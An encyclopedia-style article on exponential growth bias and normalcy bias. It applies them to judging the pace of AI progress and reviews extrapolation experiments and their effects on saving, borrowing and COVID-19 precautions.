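# Exponential growth bias and normalcy bias in judging AI progress

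## Compounding growth and two ways of misjudging it

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate compounding growth by judging it as if it were closer to linear. Economists and psychologists have looked for it in how people handle savings, debts and epidemics. Normalcy bias is the tendency to underestimate how likely or disruptive a disaster is, and so to discount warnings of it. The idea comes from disaster research on people who hear that a flood or fire is coming and carry on as before.

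Both ideas bear on artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems have improved quickly and now do part of the research that improves them. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that people tend to expect linear change but AI is advancing exponentially, so policymakers risk underestimating how fast and disruptive the change will be. They ran no experiment to test this. A test would need evidence on how AI progress is growing and separate evidence on how people judge it.

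### Four shapes of growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in each period. It grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in each period, so it always takes the same time to double, called its doubling time. After *t* periods, a linear quantity is *x*₀ + *kt* and an exponential one is *x*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*), where *x*₀ is the starting value, *k* is the fixed gain per period and *D* is the doubling time. Exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 1% interest grow exponentially but take about 70 years to double.

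If a quantity has grown from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, someone who linearizes, which means extending a curve by adding similar amounts instead of multiplying, adds the last gain of 4 in each of the next five periods and predicts 28. Doubling five times gives 256. After one period the linear prediction is only a quarter too low (12 against 16), so someone checking it then would see little sign that it will be too low by a factor of nine after five.

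Few real processes double forever. Logistic growth starts out almost exponentially, then slows as it nears a ceiling, tracing an S-shaped curve. An epidemic slows this way as it runs out of people to infect. If the same quantity has a ceiling of 100, its first four readings are 1, 2.0, 3.9 and 7.5, and ordinary measurement error would hide the difference from pure doubling. Five periods later it reaches 72, whereas pure doubling would have taken it to 256.

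Growth can also be faster than exponential, when the percentage gain rises and the doubling time shrinks. If the multiplier rises from 2 to 2.2, then 2.4, and so on to 3, the quantity reaches 923.

| Periods from now | Linear (add 4) | Logistic (ceiling of 100) | Exponential (double) | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| 3 | 20 | 39 | 64 | 110 |
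| 5 | 28 | 72 | 256 | 923 |

So 256 is the right answer only if the process keeps doubling. A forecaster who answers 256 for the process with a ceiling is too high by a factor of more than three. Some faster-than-exponential curves cannot continue even in principle. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten years, so the growth has to slow before then.

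Researchers usually plot growth of this kind on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears there as a straight line, logistic growth flattens, and faster-than-exponential growth bends upward, though the bend is easy to miss. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, plots the revenue of the leading AI companies (without Google's Gemini) on a logarithmic scale. The line looks close to straight, even though revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and, at the annualized rate to date, 8-fold in 2026. Much of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would have sped up even if neither company had grown faster than before.

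### Misjudging a quantity and doubting a warning

Exponential growth bias is an error in estimating a quantity, and experimenters can score it on problems with a right answer, such as a loan or a doubling series. Forecasts are harder to score. If extending a trend unchanged gives 256 and a person answers 72, they may have failed to multiply or may expect growth to reach a ceiling, and an experimenter can't tell which from the number alone. This problem is serious for forecasts of AI progress, because nobody knows the right answer yet.

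Normalcy bias is the tendency to give a warning less weight than the evidence for it deserves. For example, a resident hears that the river will reach the street by night, decides that the forecast must be exaggerated because they have never seen water there, and stays. This judgment does not require extending a series of numbers, and for a dam failure or an earthquake there may be no series to extend. Staying is not proof of bias, however, since someone who ignores a siren after ten false alarms may be reasoning well.

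A person can have exponential growth bias without normalcy bias, or the reverse. An actuary who calculates compound interest correctly may still refuse to leave a house in the path of a fire, while a neighbour who underestimates compound growth may leave at the first siren. The two biases can also reinforce each other when the danger itself compounds. Someone who expects a small outbreak to grow in a straight line may find an accurate warning about next month absurd. But teaching that person to calculate compound growth would not by itself make them trust whoever issued the warning.

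### When AI research speeds itself up

In self-accelerating AI research, AI systems help researchers build better AI systems, which then help more, so the growth rate of AI progress rises. People who expect an AI takeoff, a period in which AI capabilities rise much faster than before, usually expect it to happen this way.

Steady exponential progress is not evidence of self-acceleration, which would be a rise in the growth rate caused by AI's own contribution. A capability that keeps doubling every seven months has a constant growth rate, and developers might sustain that rate simply by buying more chips and hiring more people each year. A constant rate does not rule out help from AI, which might just be making up for new ideas getting harder to find.

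For a pilot survey of forecasters in 2025, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, had to define a threefold acceleration in AI progress precisely. It measured progress in "effective compute", which is how much more computing power a developer would have needed to match a newer model using the algorithms available when an older model was built. Doubling the computing power and using algorithms that need half as much of it quadruples effective compute. Under a threefold acceleration, effective compute would grow by the same factor in two years as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, a threefold acceleration would make it grow a thousandfold a year, not thirtyfold, because three years of growth would fit into one.

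METR's definition covers the rise in the growth rate and leaves the cause open, so a large enough surge of spending on chips would satisfy it too. Finding the cause is difficult because research has several inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, works with a simple model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

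(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI systems, and research compute is the computing power that runs the experiments. Doubling labour alone speeds progress up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5, because twice as many ideas have to be tested on the same machines. To make progress 1.7 times as fast through labour alone, a company would need about 2.6 times the labour. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project. They say that making progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

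### The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Arguments about the pace of AI progress rely heavily on two measures. One is METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

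METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks against the clock, and takes an average (the geometric mean) of their successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. It runs the AI system on each task six times, fits a curve for the chance of success at each task length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve as

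log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* the human time. The number *α* stands for the system's ability, and *β* for how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). If *β* stays the same, ability that climbs by equal steps will therefore produce a horizon that doubles by equal steps, and whether the progress looks linear or exponential depends on which of the two one plots. The trend over time is still a real finding, since, as Nguyen and Fithian note, release dates play no part in the fit.

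A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take human professionals, not how long the system works. It also doesn't mean that the system can do whatever a person can do in two hours. The tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, and the professionals start without context, more like a new hire than someone who knows the project. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

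By May 2026 the best systems had exceeded the range of METR's test, and METR marked any reading above 16 hours as unreliable. That November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press account that draws on The Information, puts the latest reading at about one human working week for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

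Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of 228 METR tasks is evidence against treating those multiples as multiples of capability, as O'Neill and colleagues do when they write that a seven-month doubling makes AI systems more than three times as capable each year. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI systems. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

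The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one score. It uses item-response theory, a statistical method common in school testing, to estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Epoch does not tie the score to anything outside the tests, such as human time. Nguyen and Fithian observe that this lets the index combine many benchmarks but makes the score harder to interpret. The zero point is set by convention, so a score of 170 does not represent twice the capability of a score of 85, and a doubling time has no meaning on this scale. One can still ask whether the points gained per year are increasing.

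Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now top the index, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an earlier leader, GPT-6 Astra, a score of 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's performance can vary considerably between fields, which a single score doesn't show. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A top score also doesn't guarantee competence at a job. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

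Calling AI capability exponential requires a scale on which each added unit always means the same amount of "better", as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of "hotter". In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that no existing measure provides one. This objection considerably weakens claims that AI itself is growing exponentially, but not claims about a particular number, such as the time horizon.

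### What AI now does in AI research

AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that figure from Anthropic's leadership. The company's developers produced on average eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before they had coding agents, though Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

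Newer models also help more than slightly older ones, at least on one task. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning (giving a trained model further training). Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The comparison doesn't measure how fast people work without AI.

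Models have been less successful at choosing what to work on. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to find out whether all this amounts to self-acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Tadepalli accepts that progress has accelerated but argues that AI's share falls below half once added computing power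 is counted, since a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy them more of it for experiments.

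## How people extrapolate exponential growth in experiments

Experimenters can measure exponential growth bias by inventing a quantity that grows by a hidden rule and comparing people's forecasts with the values the rule produces. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria did this in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), reporting an experiment that later work keeps returning to. They showed students a pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to predict its value five years later.

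Apart from rounding, each number is e (about 2.72) times the one before, so the correct answer, five steps later, is 22,026. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave an index less than half that figure, and two-thirds gave one less than a tenth of it, or below about 2,200.

### Using only part of the growth rate

Wagenaar and Sagaria summarized the students' answers in a formula. A series that grows as e^(*bx*), where *x* is the number of years and *b* sets the speed, multiplies by e^*b* every year. In the pollution index, *b* is 1. The students answered as if the yearly multiplier were *α*e^(*βb*), so their forecasts followed the curve (*α*e^(*βb*))^*x*. *β* is the share of the growth rate that the forecast reflects, with 1 meaning all of it. *α* is a general readiness to name large numbers, which raises the forecast by the same factor each year however fast the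 series grows.

Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that *β* was about 0.20 for most people when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the forecast grows by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, each year, so after five years the last reading of 148 becomes 148 × e, about 402. With *β* = 0.04, the forecast is 181, only about 22% above the last reading.

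Both forecasts are lower than a straight line would give. The index rose by 93 in its last year, and adding 93 five more times gives 613. Saying that people treat exponential growth as linear is therefore right about the direction of the error, but can understate its size for a series this steep. Many people had an *α* slightly above 1, which reduces the error a little. An *α* of 1.1 raises the forecast of 402 to 648.

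A high *α* can also produce a right answer for the wrong reason. Someone with a *β* of 0.2 would hit 22,026 exactly if their *α* were about 2.23. If the series grew half as fast (*b* = 0.5), the same person's answer would be more than seven times too high. The students who did better on the 1975 problems differed from the others mainly in *α*, so they may have been more willing to give large numbers but no better at seeing how fast the series grew.

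In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) report that students who forecast one year at a time did no better than students who jumped straight to the end. Both groups had the same low *β*, and the year-by-year group applied the same multiplier at every step. This fits poorly with the idea that people extrapolate linearly, because a linear forecast rises by a smaller percentage each year. These students' forecasts grew exponentially, but far too slowly.

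### Turning the series upside down

Many growing quantities can also be described as shrinking ones. Population growth is also a fall in the land available per person, and inflation is a fall in the petrol that a dollar buys. Timmers and Wagenaar suspected that people would find the shrinking version easier. In their example, an index that has fallen from 22,026 to 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403 will be at 3 five years later. Most readers find that easier to believe than a rise from 148 to 22,026 over the same period, though the arithmetic is the same.

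Thirty-five students at Utrecht saw 21 falling series for 30 seconds each and were told to answer by intuition, not by formula. One group forecast the value in 1980. The best quarter of that group gave about the answers that the exponential rule requires. The median *β* rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, but the bottom-quartile *β* stayed between 0.2 and 0.3.

For the steepest of the series that began near 25,000, the rule gives about 8 for 1980, while the median student's fitted forecast is about 24, three times too high. For a rising series of the same steepness, a *β* of 0.2 would make the forecast 37 times too low. The second group had to name the year in which the index would reach a given level, which by the rule was always 1980. Even the third-quartile answers were 1980, 1982 and 1982 for the three sets of series.

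Linear extrapolation cannot account for these answers, because the falling index above lost 694 in its last year and at that rate would drop below zero within another year. Timmers and Wagenaar argue that a falling series has already made most of its drop by the time the reader sees it, and zero limits how much further it can fall. In the rising version, the right answer is about 150 times larger than any number shown.

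They compare the rising task to testing people's strength with a 1,000-kilogram weight, which nobody can lift, so the test cannot distinguish strong people from weak ones. On that reading, the *β* of 0.20 is more a sign that the 1975 problem was too hard for everyone than a fixed property of human judgment. I expect people to show a milder bias with a slower-growing series, and much of the later work uses such series.

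The effect also appeared with graphs, but it was weaker. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 27 students 72 graphs, each with one rising and one falling curve, and asked which curve would reach the edge of the graph first. Both would always have reached it at the same time if they had continued by the rule that generated them. The students picked the falling curve 67% of the time. The preference was strong for the steepest curves and absent for the shallowest.

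### More readings, lower forecasts

More data should help people extrapolate exponential growth, since each extra reading that fits constant multiplication is further evidence for it. Wagenaar and Timmers tested this on 128 psychology students at Leiden by showing the same climb from 3 to 148 in three readings (3, 20, 148), five readings, or seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). The students had 20 seconds per problem and were asked to assume that the process would go on "uninhibited".

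The experiment also tested the psychologist Gregory Jones's rival theory that people fit a polynomial, a sum of powers such as *x*² and *x*³, to the numbers they see. The simplest polynomial that passes exactly through seven readings contains higher powers than the one through three, so it climbs faster, and people who used it should give higher forecasts when they see more readings. Timmers and Wagenaar expected lower forecasts with more readings, because they thought people judge growth from the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when more readings are taken along the same curve.

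The table compares the two for the increase from 3 to 148. The students' figures come from the lines Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to all the answers.

| Readings shown | Simplest polynomial through them | Students' forecast (fitted) | Exponential rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 737 | about 780 | about 8,100 |
| 5 | 2,625 | about 440 | about 8,100 |
| 7 | 4,035 | about 320 | about 8,100 |

Students who saw more readings made lower forecasts. The polynomial matches the forecasts of students who saw three readings but fails badly for the others. A quadratic (a curve with no power of *x* above *x*²) fitted to each set of readings does no better at explaining the drop, because it gives between 720 and 740 for all three sets.

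But students who saw fewer readings were no more sensitive to growth, as *β* was close to zero in every group. The difference was in *α*, which over the whole forecast multiplied the last reading by 7.6 with three readings, 2.2 with five and 1.9 with seven. Wagenaar and Timmers put this down to a general feeling that "it is going to be a large number" when the readings jump from 20 to 148. If the effect holds outside the classroom, someone who checks a growing number every day will expect it to grow less than someone who checks once a year.

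In the pond-and-duckweed problem, a set of three experiments published in 1979, Wagenaar and Timmers replaced the column of figures with duckweed spreading over a pond. Again, forecasts were worse when people had seen more stages of the growth.

### Is there a right answer?

In *Perception of inflation*, Jones (1984) objects more basically to these experiments that no continuation of a series is correct unless the experimenter has stated the rule behind it, which Wagenaar and his colleagues had not done. For example, a fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 and reaches 4,353 five years later. A student who gave that answer would have fitted the data but still been among the 90% whose forecasts were less than half of 22,026.

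The complaint applies to the early experiments, but a 1983 study by Gideon Keren had already addressed it. Keren gave Canadian participants the price of an object over four years ($0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00), told them that inflation had been 70% a year, and asked for the price 13 years later at the same rate. The question therefore had a clear right answer, $3.00 × 1.7^13, or about $2,971. The median answer was $20.70, less than a hundredth of that.

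Jones agreed that people made the error but disputed its cause. In Wagenaar's model, which Keren had adopted, the median participant multiplied correctly but started from $5.73 instead of $3.00 and compounded for 2.43 years instead of 13. Jones found this hard to believe, since the participants had the correct price and number of years in front of them. He thought it more likely that they never used the exponential formula and instead extended a quadratic curve. The best-fitting quadratic gives $55.40, much closer to participants' answers.

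That quadratic also matches all four known prices to within three cents, so two curves can nearly agree on four prices and later differ by a factor of more than fifty. But a straight line fits the median answer even better. The price had risen by $1.24 in the last year, and adding that amount thirteen times gives $19.12.

Keren also tested people in Israel, who had lived through high inflation and gave higher forecasts. Jones noted that these forecasts exceeded the quadratic, as one would expect if experience had taught people that prices rise faster than that. Keren replied in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model* (Keren, 1984) that the exponential model fits the same pattern if experience had raised *β* but left it still too low. Keren concluded that the existing data could not settle which calculation people perform. That seems right for the inflation data.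 The year-by-year forecasts favour a slow exponential, while the inflation medians are closer to a line or a quadratic, and people may well use different shortcuts for different problems.

Part of the disagreement also disappears if the formulas are only meant to predict people's answers. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) calls such formulas "as-if" models, which describe what a person believes about a curve at each point in time, but not how the person arrives at that belief. It then doesn't matter that nobody consciously replaces 13 years with 2.43.

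### Two models for interest

Economists have built as-if models of their own for savings and loans. In a formula by Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, a person believes that each dollar saved at interest rate *i* for *t* years will become

(1 + *i*)^((1 − *θ*)*t*)

A *θ* of zero means no error, and a larger *θ* means a larger error. This is Wagenaar and Sagaria's model with *α* fixed at 1 and *θ* equal to 1 − *β*.

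Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff instead mix linear and compound growth. If *s* is the share of the interest that a person compounds, the person expects each dollar to become

(1 + *si*)^*t* + (1 − *s*)*it*

The formula gives compound interest when *s* = 1 and simple interest, 1 + *i* × *t*, when *s* = 0. The table shows the calculation for $1,000 at 7%, with a person exactly halfway along each scale.

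| Years | Correct | Stango and Zinman, *θ* = 0.5 | Levy and Tasoff, *s* = 0.5 | Simple interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,070 | $1,034 | $1,070 | $1,070 |
| 10 | $1,967 | $1,403 | $1,761 | $1,700 |
| 30 | $7,612 | $2,759 | $3,857 | $3,100 |

Both savers greatly underestimate their balance after 30 years. Levy and Tasoff's saver gets the first year right, because nothing has compounded yet, and never expects less than simple interest would give. Stango and Zinman's saver misjudges even the first year's interest and expects a lower 30-year balance than someone who ignores compounding.

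The choice of model therefore affects how biased a person appears. Someone who always uses simple interest has an *s* of zero at every horizon. The same person's *θ* indicates no bias at one year, but rises to 0.22 at ten years and 0.44 at thirty. A researcher who compares *θ* between a study of car loans and a study of pensions could mistake the effect of different time horizons for a difference in how biased the participants are.

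The *β* of 0.20 from the pollution index also does not transfer easily to savings. It corresponds to a *θ* of 0.8, at which people would expect $1,501 after 30 years, less than half of what simple interest pays.

### Scatterplots with a straight-line control

The early experiments left open whether people misjudge exponential growth in particular or are cautious about every forecast. Lorenzo Ciccione, Mathias Sablé-Meyer and Stanislas Dehaene (2022) addressed this by having 521 people extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots. They varied how people answered (by pointing on the graph or giving a number), whether the vertical axis was linear or logarithmic, and how much random scatter surrounded the trend.

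People consistently underestimated noisy exponential trends, both when pointing and when giving numbers. They extended the linear trends precisely and with little bias, so general caution is a poor explanation for the underestimates. Reluctance to name a huge number may have lowered the forecasts in Wagenaar's experiments, but it cannot explain why someone points too low on a graph.

The three researchers explain the results with a model of an otherwise ideal observer who occasionally mistakes a noisy exponential curve for a quadratic one and extends that one instead. This is a weaker version of Jones's quadratic account. The bias shrank when the points lay exactly on the curve, which fits the model because scatter hides the small early differences between the two curves. It also shrank on a logarithmic scale, which turns the task into extending a straight line.

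Participants who knew more mathematics were also less biased, but other studies conflict with this finding. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) found in *Is my visualization better than yours* that mathematical education made no difference to how people initially read exponential graphs. Florian Hutzler, first author of a study of COVID-19 graphs, says in a University of Salzburg news report that the bias is unrelated to mathematical aptitude or experience. Participants in Yagil's *How good is the Exponential Function Discounting Formula* knew the formula for compound interest but still undervalued compounding.

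*Misperception of Exponential Growth*, by Cordes, Foltice and Langer, distinguishes between arithmetical and conceptual errors, which may help to reconcile these findings. A calculator removes arithmetical errors. Conceptual errors include not realizing that a problem calls for repeated multiplication. Knowing a formula helps more when a problem is clearly about compound interest than when it presents a scatter of points that might be a quadratic. The Dutch experiments, with their limits of 20 or 30 seconds, measured quick intuition. An analyst with a spreadsheet and an hour would make few of the same arithmetical mistakes.

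### What survives without the 1975 experiment

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, reviews a seminal study of how laypeople extrapolate exponential growth and judges it seriously flawed, but notes that researchers cite it increasingly often. He warns researchers against trusting this literature blindly and takes the case as a reminder that experienced researchers readily underestimate exponential dynamics too.

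In the 1978 experiment, the correct answer depended on how the question was read. Students who saw five yearly readings of an index had to say where it would be "after another" five years. Taken literally, that means five more multiplications and an answer of 22,026. Wagenaar and Timmers counted four, the number of steps between five readings, and got 8,100. The students' estimates were far too low by either count, but the one-year difference changed the correct answer by a factor of 2.7.

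The harshest response to such criticism would be to discard the 1975 experiment, including its figures of 90% and two-thirds and its *β* values of 0.20 and 0.04. The exact size of the error in the follow-up studies would also be uncertain, because they left the rule unstated too. Some of their comparisons would still hold. Students who saw seven readings had more evidence of constant multiplication than students who saw three, yet they gave lower forecasts, which is hard to defend whatever the true continuation was.

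Keren's result would also stand, because participants knew the inflation rate and were told to treat it as constant. The result therefore can't be explained by participants expecting growth to slow, which is often a sensible expectation about real trends. The scatterplot study has its own data and includes the linear comparison that the early work lacked.

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast tested people on real events instead of an invented rule. In March 2020, they asked people to estimate the number of known coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, and compared the estimates with the recorded counts. People guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, as if the growth were nearly linear. On average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Because they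 were estimating past cases, the study doesn't show how far off their forecasts for the following month would have been.

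## What growth errors do to saving, borrowing and epidemic response

The students who misjudged the pollution index had nothing at stake. A household that makes the same mistake about a loan or a pension could lose a lot of money, and a person who makes it about an epidemic could catch the disease. Researchers have therefore checked whether people who do badly on growth problems borrow more, save less and take fewer precautions. On the whole they do, but most of the evidence is correlational.

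### Loans

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used two questions from the 1977 and 1983 US Survey of Consumer Finances. Interviewers asked for the total cost of repaying a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. Someone might answer $1,200 and 20%. The rate on that loan is 35%, because the borrower pays part of it back every month and owes the full $1,000 only at the start. Of the respondents, 98% gave a rate too low for their own repayment figure.

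Households with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to income, lower savings rates and lower net worth, and kept less of their portfolios in shares. Their long-term debt was no higher relative to income. Stango and Zinman, whose model predicts this pattern, adjusted for many other household characteristics.

It is less clear that the survey questions measure exponential growth bias. McKenzie and Liersch, in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, point out that forgetting the falling balance is a different mistake from failing to appreciate compounding. The arithmetic supports them. The borrower owes about $542 on average over the year, and $200 is 37% of that, so someone who kept track of the balance but ignored compounding completely would answer 37%, slightly above the true rate. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, add that the survey did not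 reward accuracy and took only one measurement per person. The result is evidence that people who misunderstand loan terms have weaker finances, but it is less convincing evidence that compounding is what they misunderstand.

### Retirement savings

McKenzie and Liersch asked 99 students at the University of California, San Diego, how much someone would have after depositing $400 a month for 40 years at 10% annual interest. The correct answer is about $2.3 million. The researchers told half the students to use a calculator or scratch paper, and that group's median answer was $211,200, less than a tenth of the correct amount. Most of them had added up 40 years of deposits ($192,000) and then added 10% once. Simple interest on each deposit for every year it stayed in the account would have brought the total to $585,600, so their answers were far below even a linear forecast.

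In a second experiment, 100 students estimated how much Bill would have to save each month to catch up with Alan, who started 20 years earlier. Alan saves $100 a month for 40 years, and both earn 10% interest. Bill would have to save $773 a month, but the median answer was $200. Anyone who believes $200 is enough will see little harm in waiting to save.

Underestimating growth does not necessarily make people save less, though. Someone set on retiring with $500,000 who underestimates growth will overestimate how much they need to deposit. In the first experiment, the students named a savings goal, and nearly all overestimated the monthly deposit needed to reach it at 10%.

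Levy and Tasoff work out which effect should be stronger if people plan their spending over their whole lives. The bias makes saving look less rewarding and future income look more valuable today. At 7% interest, $7,612 due in 30 years is worth $1,000 now. A person who expects only simple interest would value it at $2,455, feel richer and spend more. In their model, people with the bias spend too much early in life, as long as they are willing to postpone a good deal of spending when saving pays better.

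In one study, a representative sample of Americans received ten problems about growing assets. One problem was to work out what $100 growing at 10% per period would be worth after 20 periods (about $673). The 569 people who finished had a week, could use any tools they liked, and earned up to $0.80 per answer. A third answered as if nothing compounded, and only 4% compounded fully. The median participant compounded about half of the interest.

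Levy and Tasoff had data on the savings and investments of 296 of these people. Those who compounded correctly had 55% more than fully biased people of the same income, age, sex, education and household size in the raw sample, and 90% more when the sample was weighted to match the US population. The gap was about $88,000 to $93,000. The 55% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 120%.

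Gopi Shah Goda and co-authors found a smaller gap in another representative US sample. Levy and Tasoff (2017) report in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* that about a third of that sample was also fully biased, and that unbiased people had 40% more retirement savings at retirement age, or about $50,000. Levy and Tasoff were on Goda's team, so this is not a fully independent check.

### From correlation to cause

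A gap of 40% or 90% does not mean that teaching people about compounding would raise their savings by that much. Wealth may improve understanding, because people who own investments can watch them compound. Careful people may also be more likely both to use a calculator in a survey and to pay into a pension. The score partly reflects who uses a calculator, since in Levy and Tasoff's national sample, the 6% who reported using an online calculator compounded 84% of the interest on average, against 52% for everyone else.

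Measurement error usually has the opposite effect, making a real link look weaker than it is. Only 62% of the people in the control group who looked fully biased on the first ten problems looked fully biased on the next ten. *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (McGowan, Lunn and Robertson, 2019) cites Goda's finding that impatience, another possible explanation for low savings, has only a low correlation with the bias.

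A change in US law provides better evidence of cause. Levy and Tasoff recount that Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman returned to the survey data in 2011 and found that people with larger errors had paid higher rates on personal loans before lenders had to disclose annual interest rates. The gap narrowed after disclosure became mandatory. If biased borrowers had paid more only because they were poorer or less reliable, disclosure should have made little difference. The finding suggests that lenders had been profiting from a misunderstanding, though it doesn't show whether the bias affected how much people borrowed or saved.

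McKenzie and Liersch randomly showed 250 employees of a Fortune 100 company either their current retirement balance or their projected balance at age 65. Interest in saving more rose among 41% of those who saw the projection and 27% of those who saw the current balance, but the researchers did not measure actual deposits. In another experiment, students who learned that saving $200 a month would grow to $1,168,000 became more motivated to save than students who did not, yet both groups wanted to save the same amount each month.

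### Forecasting COVID-19 cases

Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2021), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, asked 334 people recruited online in 43 countries to forecast real outbreaks early in the pandemic. Participants saw three weeks of case counts from an unnamed country and predicted the next two weeks. They earned a small bonus for a forecast within 5% of the actual count.

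The median forecast missed 42% of the growth after one week and 46% after two. Banerjee and colleagues measured this on a logarithmic scale, which makes the error look smaller than it was in cases. If cases had grown a hundredfold, missing 46% of the growth on that scale would have meant predicting only a twelvefold rise. Early in the outbreaks, the actual count two weeks ahead averaged 9,189, while the median forecast was 1,081. The forecasts curved upward, but they were closer to a straight line than to the actual path.

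Some of this error may come from the researchers' choice of outbreaks. They used Germany, the United States, France and Spain because the virus had hit those countries hard. A forecaster who expected growth to slow was wrong about all four, but might have been right about a country that contained its outbreak.

People with a larger bias reported following fewer safety measures in the previous week. They also found it more acceptable for others to break the rules and were more satisfied with their government's response. The link with people's own behaviour was weak, and some estimates are significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. More-biased people stayed at home less and avoided gatherings less, but wore masks more. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who go out more have more need of a mask. This is plausible, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the result.

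A second surprise was that people in countries with more than 1,000 cases were more biased than people in countries with fewer than 100. Keren's results from Israel had suggested the opposite. Banerjee and colleagues speculate that people in badly hit countries had grown tired of the subject.

They don't claim that the bias caused the behaviour. They randomly assigned only the format of the data, and people who saw numbers made less biased forecasts than people who saw a graph, as in the Dutch experiments. Lammers, Crusius and Gast come closer to a causal test because they corrected people's misperceptions and then measured support for social distancing.

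*Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (Berg, Lungu and colleagues, 2022) is the protocol for a systematic review, which could show whether the link with behaviour appears consistently across studies. By February 2022 the team had found only about a dozen studies, which they considered too different to combine statistically. They planned to submit the review to a journal in June 2023. The protocol lists the effects of the bias as a theme but gives no results.

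### Whether people know they are wrong

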